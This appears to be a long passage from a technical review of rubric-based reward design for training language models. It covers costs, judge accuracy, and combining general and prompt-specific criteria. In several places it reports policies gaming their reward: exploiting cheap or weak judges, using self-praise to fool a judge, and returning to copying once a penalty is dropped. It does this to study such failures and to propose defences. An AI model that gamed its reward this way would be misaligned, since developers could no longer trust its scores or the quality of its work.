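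To limit the number of criteria, Shao and colleagues remove any added criterion on which all the rollouts get the same score and keep those on which the scores vary most. The evolving rubrics raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with training on only the initial criteria, and the advantage grew as training continued. A higher training reward didn't always mean a higher benchmark score, so outside tests are still needed.

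Both methods mainly address omissions. They can also discourage behavior that fools a judge, such as self-praise, but only if a criterion covers that behavior and the judge recognizes it. Neither paper measures how often its training judge gave credit by mistake. But a weak judge did surprisingly little harm in *DR Tulu*. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, both wrote and judged the criteria, the average benchmark score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

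Under the rule for removing criteria, the system deletes a penalty once it has stopped the copying, because every rollout then gets the same score on it. If copying returns, nothing discourages it until GPT-4.1 writes a new criterion against it. Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores also resembles the reweighting that did worse than ordinary training in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments. The DR Tulu system still improved, perhaps because it keeps adding new criteria.

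## What prompt-specific rubrics cost

Most of the remedies for reward hacking cost money. A stronger judge is more expensive per verdict, and criteria added during training have to be written and then applied to every rollout. Even a basic rubric has three costs: writing the criteria once for each prompt, judging every rollout against them, and checking that they are sound, which developers should do but often skip. With fixed axes, a developer writes and checks only a few guides for the whole dataset, so nearly all the cost is judging, and the judge has fewer questions to answer.

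### Counting the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One pass through the prompts produces about 320,000 rollouts. The table shows how much work this creates for the judge.

| Reward | Judgments | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Four fixed axes, scored separately | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
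| Rubric, one call per criterion | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Rubric, one call per rollout | 2.4 million | 320,000 |

A real run may take more or less than one pass. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 96. Judging each criterion separately would take about 3.5 million verdicts if the 96 are prompts, but only 216,000 if they are rollouts. In their most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each response one rating, which avoided most of these verdicts.

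When a model writes the rubrics, writing them is a small part of the total cost, because the generator writes each rubric once and the judge then uses it for 16 × 7.5 = 120 verdicts per pass.

The balance changes when experts write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues describe human annotation as costly but give no price. If each criterion took five minutes, writing the roughly 150,000 criteria in the 20,000 rubrics would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. HealthBench's physicians wrote about 185 criteria each on average, and at that rate the job would need about 800 physicians. This is a strong reason to have a model write the criteria with reference answers, which worked about as well as having physicians write them in the HealthBench experiment.

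### One call for the whole rubric

Putting all the criteria in one call cuts the number of calls by a factor of 7.5 in this example, but the cost falls much less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the difference in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using three relatively cheap judge models. The judges gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 responses, dialogues and essays, first with one call per criterion and then with one call per rubric. The last two columns show their costs scaled up to 2.4 million verdicts. These figures are rough estimates, since the price also depends on the length of the responses and rubrics.

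| Judge | 5,003 verdicts, separate calls | 5,003 verdicts, one call per rubric | 2.4 million, separate calls | 2.4 million, one call per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | $880 | $490 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | $9,900 | $5,500 |

Grading criteria together instead of in separate calls cut the number of calls by 80%, but the cost by only 19% to 45%. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge generates, and it writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for text repeated across calls, such as the judge's instructions, and this discount made the separate calls cheaper.

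The effect on accuracy was mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of three judges with human labels on nine datasets, for 27 comparisons in total. The two methods were equivalent to within five points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. In the four with clear differences, one call was about 6 points more accurate for two judges on essays by language learners, and about 5 points less accurate for one judge on long answers and another on chatbot replies. The rubrics averaged about five criteria and never had more than ten, so the results may not apply to RubricHub's writing and medical rubrics, which average more than 30.

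Individual verdicts can change even if accuracy stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, judging HealthBench responses, gave the same verdict under both methods on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. The second figure is much lower because a conversation can have up to ten criteria, and one changed verdict is enough to break the match. The models' repeated judgments agreed at least 98% of the time, so the changes aren't random noise. The experiment measured consistency, so it doesn't establish which of two conflicting verdicts was right.

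In GRPO, a change in the judge's verdicts matters only if it affects some rollouts and not others, so a judge's accuracy on fixed responses doesn't fully show how it will affect training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the number of criteria per call is one of the judge settings that substantially influence the trained policy, and that more accurate judgments don't always produce a better policy.

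### Two measured training runs

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, judging took far longer than training. With 25 samples per checklist item, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Training on the resulting pairs took about 3 hours on the same kind of machine. The checklist paper also reports the time with fewer samples:

| Samples per item | Grading time (hours) |
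|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Going from 25 samples to 5 cut grading time by more than half. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about the same with any number of samples, but FollowBench scores fell with fewer samples, especially on constraints about content and the situation the user describes. A single noisy score may be reliable enough for a clear requirement but not for an ambiguous one.

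The paper's comparison with fixed axes also involved unequal amounts of judging. A checklist with five items and 25 samples per item needs 125 scores per response, whereas the fixed axes needed four ratings. The checklist trained a better model, but the experiment doesn't show what the fixed axes could have achieved with as much judging.

DPO needed only two graded responses per prompt. GRPO with 16 rollouts would have needed eight times as many in a single pass.

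The training run in *Autorubric* was much smaller. Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each, and set aside 81 for validation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Gemini 3 Flash judged the rollouts for about $12 in total. The 12,800 rollouts required about 95,000 verdicts, or roughly 8,000 per dollar. At that price, 2.4 million verdicts would cost about $300.

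That is about a thirtieth of the estimate for Gemini 3.8 Flash with separate calls. The models, prompts and settings differed, and about 90% of the text that Gemini 3.8 Flash generated was reasoning before the verdict. The choice of judge and how much it reasons can therefore affect the cost more than the number of criteria does.

The $12 excludes the experts' time, and it is uncertain how much the model improved. The reported improvement of 0.039 in the average rubric score is probably too high, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint, step 25, and to measure its improvement. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the improvement was 0.023, too small to rule out chance. The average score on the training prompts also fell in the last two of the five passes, and about half the money for judging was spent on steps after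 the best checkpoint.

### Whether rubrics make small judges good enough

Rubrics could pay for themselves if they let a developer use a smaller judge. Gunjal and colleagues argue that rubrics reduce dependence on large judges, and the experiment with four judges gives this some support. The table shows the score of the policy trained with each judge. Both columns used one judge call per rollout, so the rubric added only the cost of writing it and of a longer prompt.

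| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy with a rubric than any of the larger judges did without one. On these figures, a developer could replace a 32-billion-parameter judge that has no rubric with a 7-billion-parameter judge that has one, without getting a worse policy.

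Gunjal and colleagues also say that rubrics make the results more consistent across judges, but the scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without. If the smallest judge is excluded, the span without rubrics drops to 0.5 points, while the span with rubrics stays at 2.9. The 14-billion-parameter judge did worse than the smaller one when both had rubrics, which suggests that differences of a point or two are partly due to chance.

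A more serious objection to a cheap judge is that the policy exploits it more, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B. Giving both judges rubrics didn't close the gap. Their judges gave a separate verdict on each criterion, so the result may not carry over exactly to a single overall rating. Still, a cheap judge that does well in a short run could do worse in a longer one, because the policy has more time to find the judge's mistakes. The safest way to save money is to train with the cheap judge and have a stronger one grade a sample of rollouts at regular intervals. If the cheap judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's do not, the developer can stop training.

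### Ways to judge for less

The simplest saving is to have the judge write less. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions and varied whether the judge explained its verdict. Compared with the usual order, in which the judge explains first, leaving out the explanation produced a better policy in 8 of 16 comparisons, did worse in 7 and tied in 1. Putting the explanation after the verdict did best in 12 of the 16. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes later can't change the verdict. In principle, a developer could ask for this order but stop the judge after the verdict, and get the same verdicts with much less text.

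Another option is to judge with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the verdict from a language model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to generate text. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the policy's rubric score on scientific questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts as text took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it scored 0.594. However, the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a higher rubric score can accompany worse responses.

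Companies now sell judges of this kind. TypeSafe's Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer, and it gave all 5,003 verdicts in the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch for about 6 cents. In 27 comparisons with the three language models making separate calls, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. However, it tends to make the same mistakes as the language models. On the verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, they gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore saves money but adds little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't train a policy with Jev, so it isn't known how easily a policy could exploit it.

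A developer can also skip some criteria, since many get the same verdict for every rollout and cancel out in GRPO. The difficulty is knowing which ones they are before paying the judge. Rubric Response Theory, the method by Yazdani and colleagues, offers a way to predict this from each criterion's difficulty $b_j$ and discrimination $a_j$. The expected information from criterion $j$ about a rollout of quality $z$ is

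$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P(1-P)}, \qquad u = a_j(z - b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $P$ is the predicted chance that the rollout meets the criterion. For a rollout with $z = 0$ and a discrimination of 1, a criterion with difficulty 0 has an information value of about 0.64. One with difficulty −3, which almost every such rollout meets, has about 0.015. The method adds up these values over the group, judges the criterion with the highest total, updates its estimates of quality and chooses again.

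With only half the criteria judged, Rubric Response Theory produced a policy that scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them, averaged over four datasets. On the medical and scientific data, judging time fell by about 49% and training steps were 24% to 29% shorter. But Rubric Response Theory with every criterion scored more than a point higher, so halving the judging lost most of the method's gain over ordinary GRPO. Choosing half the criteria at random and scoring them with the same method lowered the score by only about another half point. Each condition had one training run, so a difference that small could be chance.

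### The cost of checking

None of these figures includes checking the rubrics, and *Autorubric* describes validating them as an open problem. Automated repair takes few model calls compared with judging. If each step in RubricArmor's loop takes one call, a round takes about six, and seven rounds take 42. For 20,000 prompts, that is at most 840,000 calls, which the developer makes only once.

Reviewing every rubric by hand would be slow, but reviewing a sample is manageable. At an assumed one minute per criterion, reading all 150,000 criteria would take 2,500 hours, while reading 200 randomly chosen rubrics would take 25 hours. If 10% of the sample had a serious fault, the rate across all the rubrics would probably be between 6% and 14%. The developer would then know whether the generator needs improvement, but the faulty rubrics outside the sample would remain.

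### Writing a rubric at the moment of use

A rubric can also guide a model after training. When a user types a prompt, one model writes a rubric, the main model writes several responses, and a judge picks the best. Zhang and colleagues found that this selection improved responses, and so did revising a response with the judge's help.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) calls adding task-specific criteria to a judge's prompt "virtually cost free". That is fair for reading the criteria, but the system also has to write a rubric for each new prompt and generate several responses to choose from. With four responses, each judged once, it makes nine model calls (one for the rubric, four for the responses and four for the judging), compared with one for an ordinary chatbot.

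At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch measured, judging four responses would cost about 0.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.5 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is trivial for a contract or a medical question, but a service with a million prompts a day would spend $4,000 to $45,000 daily, before the cost of the extra responses. The delay may matter more to the user. On most of the datasets, the three judges typically took 4 to 30 seconds to apply a rubric to one response. The system can write the rubric while the main model is writing the four responses, then judge them in parallel, but the user still has to wait for the judge.

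Training spreads its cost over all later use, because the finished policy needs no rubric or judge. Selecting responses at the time of use costs the same for every new prompt, and after 80,000 prompts the system has judged as many responses as in one pass of the training example. Selection is therefore easiest to justify when a mistake would be expensive, when a very cheap judge is accurate enough, or when the user can reuse the rubric, as for a weekly report with fixed requirements.

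## Combining general principles with prompt-specific criteria

A developer can use fixed and prompt-specific criteria together. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* argues against relying on fixed criteria, but it includes the same fixed item in all 130,000 of its checklists.

### What a general item catches

The researchers added this item, which requires a direct, on-topic response in a suitable tone, to stop policies from writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

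Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, and the checklist has three items of weight 100: the letter names the company, describes the applicant's sales experience, and explains why the applicant wants the job. A policy could write, "Open by naming Acme, describe your five years in sales, then say why the role appeals to you." A lenient judge might pass all three items even though the response isn't a letter. The person or model writing the checklist is unlikely to include "is a letter, not advice about one", because it seems too obvious.

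With the shared item, which also has a weight of 100, the advice scores 300 out of 400 instead of full marks. But a real letter that leaves out the applicant's reasons also scores 300. Even at full weight, a general item is only one part of an average, so a developer who wants failure on it to override the other items needs a veto.

General items suit faults that can occur on any prompt, such as padding, digression and the wrong tone. Model-written rubrics often neglect these faults. Mahmoud and colleagues found that RubricHub gives little weight to avoiding faults. The evidence that general items fix the problem is weaker. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, a fixed set of universal requirements raised two scores and lowered two others. The checklist item also combines two conditions in one question, and judges often give full credit to a response that meets only one part of a compound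 criterion.

### A constitution as a prior

Shan and Shao use probability to relate general and specific criteria. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of criteria. A constitution corresponds to a prior distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$, which represents the criteria likely to matter before anyone has seen the prompt. A prompt-specific rubric comes from the conditional distribution $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. A domain rubric comes from $P(\mathcal{R} \mid \mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a domain such as medicine.

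A developer can write a criterion for directness once and reuse it, because it belongs in almost every rubric whatever the prompt. A length limit might belong in 5% of all rubrics, but in nearly every rubric for prompts that ask for "at most 25 words".

There are many levels between a constitution and a prompt-specific rubric. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one of the middle levels to judge models that operate software through its screen. The system sorts each instruction into one of eight task families and retrieves a stored rubric for that family. If the task is to read a value from the screen, the rubric requires the judge to check the answer against screenshots. The system can then add cues for the individual instruction.

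Shan and Shao also interpret reward hacking as overfitting to a single guess at the right criteria, which suggests training on several plausible rubrics for each prompt. That helps only if some of them contain the criterion that a single rubric would miss, and sampling more rubrics didn't help judges on RubricBench.

The account is mostly an analogy, as Shan and Shao acknowledge. Bayes' rule would give

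$$P(\mathcal{R} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \mathcal{R})\,P(\mathcal{R})}{P(x)}$$

To apply it, a system would need $P(x \mid \mathcal{R})$, the probability that a user would type this prompt if these were the right criteria. Rubric generators normally write a list of criteria directly from the prompt, without estimating this probability.

The analogy also breaks down for safety. Strong enough evidence can override any prior belief that isn't certain, but a developer doesn't want a harmful prompt to override a safety rule. In the RubricBench example of a lurid request about a celebrity, the generator adapted its criteria to the prompt and required sensory detail. A rule that must hold for every prompt has to be a fixed item or a veto that the generator can't adapt.

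### An overall rating alongside the rubric

Weng and colleagues combine specific criteria with the most general standard possible, a rating of the whole response. Their method works as follows:

1. A small model gives the prompt a broad task label, or a general label if the task is unclear.
2. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric, using a template common to all prompts and extra instructions for that kind of task.
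3. Another model finds explicit constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit, and writes verification programs for them.
4. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, 0.5 or 0). It also rates the whole response from 0 to 10 without using the rubric.

The reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the weighted rubric score, $s_c$ is the share of programs that the response passes, and $s_g$ is the overall rating divided by 10. If the prompt has no programs, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$. Weng and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ during training because they expect specific requirements to matter more as responses improve, but they didn't systematically test other schedules.

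They include the overall rating because a judge that scores criteria separately can miss how the parts of a response fit together. But an overall rating is prone to what educators call the halo effect, where a good general impression can hide specific faults. According to the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), educators adopted rubrics largely to limit such biases.

The next table shows what each part contributes. The first two columns of results measure how well each reward picks the best response on the newer version of RewardBench, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge. The last two give a 7-billion-parameter policy's scores after training on that reward. Before this training, the policy scored 57.1 on IFEval and 50.4 on WritingBench.

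| Reward | RewardBench: overall | RewardBench: precise instructions | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 80.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 54.4 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and rating | 84.7 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, rating and programs | 85.1 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 59.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 84.1 | 66.2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |

On RewardBench, the rubric alone did worse than the overall rating, even on precise instructions, where prompt-specific criteria should help most. Combining the two scores did much better than using either alone, so their errors seem to differ. However, the comparison didn't include an average of two separate overall ratings, so part of the gain may come from averaging two noisy scores.

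Adding the rating to the rubric raised the overall RewardBench score by 7.7 points, but it raised the trained policy's scores by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. The programs helped more on IFEval, adding 3.5 points.

Using the rubric instead of the overall rating as the reward improved writing but barely changed IFEval scores, the reverse of the pattern in the ARES experiment. The training prompts may explain the difference, since Weng and colleagues used 5,000 writing prompts, each with its own criteria, while the ARES questions came from web documents.

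A general rating also makes the reward less dependent on the rubric generator. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open model, the RewardBench score fell from 77.0 to 75.0 with the rubric alone, but only from 85.1 to 84.5 with the full reward. They didn't repeat the training with the new rubrics.

Developers of large commercial models also seem to use both kinds of criteria, but Shan and Shao warn that such practices are often only partly documented. They list Moonshot's Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports suggest rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues, which are closer to a domain rubric than to criteria for one prompt. DeepSeek-V4's report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify.

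### General rules for writing specific criteria

A general text can also guide the writing of criteria instead of serving as one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, call such a text a meta-rubric. It tells a judge model how to write criteria, which ones to prioritize and which failures are unacceptable. The judge then applies it to two responses at a time:

1. The judge lists the main differences between the responses.
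2. It follows the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria that address those differences.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. The system takes the weighted average of these comparisons.
5. Programs add a bonus or penalty for each constraint that code can check.

During training, the system picks one rollout at random and compares the others with it, which requires far fewer comparisons than matching every pair.

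Experts wrote the first meta-rubric, and Jia and colleagues improved it by automated search. In each round, a model proposed 32 edited versions, and the system kept the four that best reproduced human preferences on about 2,000 pairs of responses. The editing model received only each version's accuracy, not the pairs, so it couldn't write rules for particular prompts. A separate process with human review added rules for individual domains.

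Both the general text and the specific criteria affected the score. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the full system scored 90.7 on the newer RewardBench, compared with 85.4 when it used the experts' original meta-rubric and 86.2 when the judge wrote criteria from the prompt without seeing the responses. Domain rules added 1.4 points on Chinese conversations from more than 40 categories.

Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with this reward in place of an ordinary reward model. The policy averaged 71.3 over five tests, compared with 68.4 when trained with the reward model. Most of the gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score was 10.6 points higher. The average gain on the other four was about 1 point. The experiment used a single policy, so it is uncertain how far the result generalizes.

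Because the criteria depend on the pair, rollouts for the same prompt can face different standards. Suppose one rollout is much more accurate than the comparison response and another has a much better tone, with no other differences. If the judge writes one criterion for each pair, both rollouts score 2, because dividing by the total weight cancels a lone criterion's weight. GRPO would then reward both improvements equally, even if accuracy matters far more. Weng and colleagues avoid this by fixing the rubric before they sample any rollouts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge another risk, which is that a judge shown both responses may form a preference before it writes the criteria.

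### Distilling many criteria into a few

The strongest case for general criteria comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. Their method, often called Auto-Rubric, starts with specific criteria and compresses them into one reusable set:

1. A model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and writes criteria that explain the preference.
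2. A judge applies the criteria. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises them, up to ten times.
3. After every ten pairs, the system selects a varied subset of all the criteria so far.
4. When new pairs add little variety, the process stops, and a model organizes the criteria under a few broad headings.

To measure variety, the system represents the text of each criterion as a vector and computes the coding rate of a set $R$:

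$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\right)$$

Here the columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. For vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate unchanged, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning, whose vector is at right angles to the first, raises it to about 1.10.

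The process stopped after only 70 pairs and produced about 60 criteria under five headings. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 on the newer RewardBench, up from 74.4 without them. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2. However, another 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 90.9 over four tests, higher than any judge in the paper that used the distilled criteria.

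Which criteria are used seems to matter less than having some. On the newer RewardBench, Qwen3-32B scored 75.6 without criteria, 79.1 with a random selection from the pool and 82.3 with the chosen set, so the random selection provided about half the gain. With Qwen3-8B, an earlier method that inferred general principles from preferences did almost as well, averaging 84.5 over the four tests compared with 84.6.

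Xie and colleagues also used their judge to choose pairs for DPO, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares the result with the prompt-specific checklists.

| Criteria | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-specific checklists | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Distilled general set | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

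After the adjustments, the general set leads by 8.6 and 5.1 points. This suggests that one good set of criteria can train a better conversational model than 130,000 separate checklists. But the comparison isn't controlled, because Xie and colleagues copied the checklist results from the checklist paper, and differences in the judge or the training setup could explain some of the gap. They also give no results here for IFEval, InFoBench or FollowBench, where prompt-specific checklists had their clearest advantage.

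Jia and colleagues got a much less favorable result when they tested the distilled criteria. With Qwen3-235B scoring one response at a time, the criteria reached 74.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 90.9 for their own system, which also scored responses one at a time. But Xie and colleagues had reached 79.1 with a smaller judge and criteria from the same source, UltraFeedback, so the later test may understate how well the method can perform.

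Other systems reuse criteria in different ways. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compresses criteria for individual examples into one rubric for judging the output of multimodal models. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes a method that starts with a library of rubrics and finds or writes training prompts to fit them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* as an example of such a library, with rubrics written by people, models or both.

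### Whether a few axes could replace the criteria

Xie and colleagues conclude from the early stopping point that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. If so, every prompt-specific criterion may be just an instance of a general axis such as accuracy or completeness, and a judge could score the axes directly. HealthBench labels each of its prompt-specific criteria with one of five general axes, and Gunjal and colleagues recommend that a rubric cover accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety.

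A general axis can't replace the specific criteria grouped under it. "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" belongs under accuracy, but a judge given only the word "accuracy" still has to work out the dose. The label also doesn't show how much each criterion matters. A response with the wrong dose and a response with the wrong year for a medical guideline each contain one factual error, and both might get 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even though only the wrong dose could harm the patient.

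Early stopping doesn't show that the detail is unnecessary either, because the coding rate depends on how similar the criteria's wording is. A criterion that requires 150 mEq and one that requires 780 mEq would probably have very similar vectors, so the system would treat the second as nearly redundant, even though a response that satisfies one would fail the other.

The objection is stronger when the judge can supply the missing detail itself. For example, a judge that can identify the right treatment for acidosis may need only a reminder to check accuracy. However, judges often failed to identify what the difficult prompts in RubricBench required.

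A general axis also covers errors nobody anticipated, so Zhao and colleagues added a general check for factual errors to their detailed rubrics on pancreatic cancer.

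## Whether users can steer a model through its criteria

A readable rubric lets users steer a model only if editing the rubric changes the answer in the way they intended. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a walking tour of Lisbon for elderly visitors, and the criteria for that prompt appear beside the answer: the route includes rest breaks, avoids steep streets and covers less than three kilometers. The user can read the list to learn what a judge would look for, and can edit it if the software lets them delete a criterion, add one or change a weight.

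### What a control needs

To be useful as a control, a criterion has to meet four requirements:

- It changes the output when someone uses it.
- It keeps its meaning from one prompt to the next.
- It exists before the answer does.
- The user can judge it, which means knowing whether they want it and whether the answer meets it.

The table applies them to one criterion from the walking tour and to a general "brevity" setting.

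| Requirement | "Includes rest breaks" | "Brevity" |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Only if the answer would have left them out | Usually |
| Keeps its meaning | No | Yes, although the right length varies |
| Exists before the answer | Yes, if a model writes it from the prompt alone | Yes |
| The user can judge it | Yes | Yes |

The criterion "Includes rest breaks" is clear and useful for a prompt about planning a tour for elderly visitors, but it doesn't apply to a question about tax. Users can learn what a brevity setting does and leave it alone, but they have to read prompt-specific criteria every time. Many of RubricHub's rubrics have more than 30 criteria, which could take longer to read than the answer. Users have less to reread if they repeat a task, such as a company that plans the same kind of tour every week.

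A criterion can also be clear and have no effect. Yazdani and colleagues found that most criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group. For example, if every plausible tour for elderly visitors includes rest breaks, a criterion requiring them changes nothing. Deleting that criterion may change nothing either, because the model can still include breaks, so a user who wants a tour without them has to say so.

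The criteria that help a judge most can be the least suitable for a user trying to steer the model. With the criterion "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", a judge with no medical training can grade answers to the bicarbonate question. But a user who needs to ask for the dose can't tell whether the criterion is right, and showing it to them gives away the answer. Someone also has to work out the answer before writing the criterion. A checklist written from the prompt alone, as in TICK, doesn't require the answer in advance, but it contains less knowledge.

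### Why a training rubric is not a control

A training rubric affects the model only through the reward, and the finished model answers without it. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, present this as an advantage of their method, since running the finished model requires no rubric or judge and therefore no extra computation.

Editing a rubric after training has no effect on the model. A developer could edit it and train again, but one rubric among 20,000 would have little influence, and any change in the model's habits would affect every user. A new prompt usually has no training rubric to edit.

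Rubric training can still make a model easier to steer through prompts. Checklist training and the rubric training by He and colleagues both made models better at following instructions.

### Criteria in the prompt

The simplest way to let users steer a model through criteria is to put the criteria in the prompt. One model drafts a list, the user edits it, and the main model receives the edited list with the original request.

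*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) tested whether strong models can write to a rubric. The tasks were open-ended, such as reviewing a film or designing a house for someone who lives upside down, and the rubrics described writing styles. The models received either the task alone or the task with a rubric and a target score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the responses against the rubric, out of 100.

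| What the model received | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 80.1 | 71.0 |
| The task and rubric, with a low target | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| The task and rubric, with an extremely high target | 96.3 | 97.9 |

The low target is the more informative test because a rubric might raise scores simply by making the prompt longer, which could improve responses in general, but that wouldn't explain a fall from 80 to 14. The models could apply the rubric well enough to produce responses that went against it. The experiment is weaker evidence about quality, because the judge graded only how well each response fitted the rubric.

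Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy also followed prompt-specific rubrics well when they were in its prompt. But a criterion in the prompt is an ordinary instruction, and the user could have typed "include rest breaks" without a rubric. The rubric helps by suggesting the criterion to someone who wouldn't have thought of rest breaks but recognizes at once that elderly visitors need them.

### Choosing among several responses

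The user can also edit the criteria that a judge uses to pick the best of several responses. If the system stores the judge's verdicts, changing a criterion's weight can immediately change which response ranks first, without generating new text.

This control can only choose from what the model has already written. If a fraction $p$ of responses meets a criterion, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent responses meets it is

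$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With four responses, the chance that at least one meets a criterion is 76% if the model meets it 30% of the time, but only 8% if the model meets it 2% of the time. Selecting among responses is therefore least effective when users want something the model rarely produces, which is also when they most need a way to steer it.

Gallego had a judge use the relevant rubric to pick the best of $N$ responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B, and did the same for a version of the model he had trained to follow such rubrics. The trained version scored higher for every $N$ and needed fewer samples to reach a given score. Both versions improved with more samples, but this is partly automatic if the same judge picked and scored the responses, because the highest of eight scores can't be lower than the highest of the first four.

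### Revising a draft

Revision can add content that none of the drafts contain. The system writes a response, a critic compares it with the criteria and suggests changes, and a model rewrites the response. If the user thinks of another criterion after reading the draft, the next round can include it.

Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, used this process to adapt stories to a reader's taste:

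1. A model writes a story without any information about the reader.
2. Another prompt has the model infer the reader's preferences from past choices or reviews and describe them as a persona.
3. The model, acting as that reader, writes three to five criteria.
4. It scores the story on each criterion, explains the scores and suggests changes.
5. The model revises the story, and the last two steps repeat up to seven times.

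To find out what the rubric contributed, Ueda and Takayanagi removed it from some versions and removed the persona from others, so that the critic saw only the raw history. The first column of results below shows how often model judges preferred each version to a story written in one attempt with the reader's history in the prompt. The second shows average ratings out of 10, also from models, on a separate set of shorter film plots.

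| What the critic used | Wins on longer stories | Rating on film plots |
|---|---|---|
| History | 41% | 7.53 |
| Persona | 55% | 7.49 |
| History and rubric | 66% | 7.36 |
| Persona and rubric | 67% | 7.49 |

On the longer stories, the rubric added 25 points when the critic used the raw history and 12 when it used the persona. With a rubric, the persona made almost no difference. The rubric didn't help on the film plots, where the version without a rubric or persona had the highest average. Ueda and Takayanagi suggest that the plots were too short to improve much and that model judges tend to give similar scores to everything. The results for the longer stories also have a weakness, because on average about half of the comparisons had to be thrown out when the judge changed its verdict after the order of the stories was swapped.

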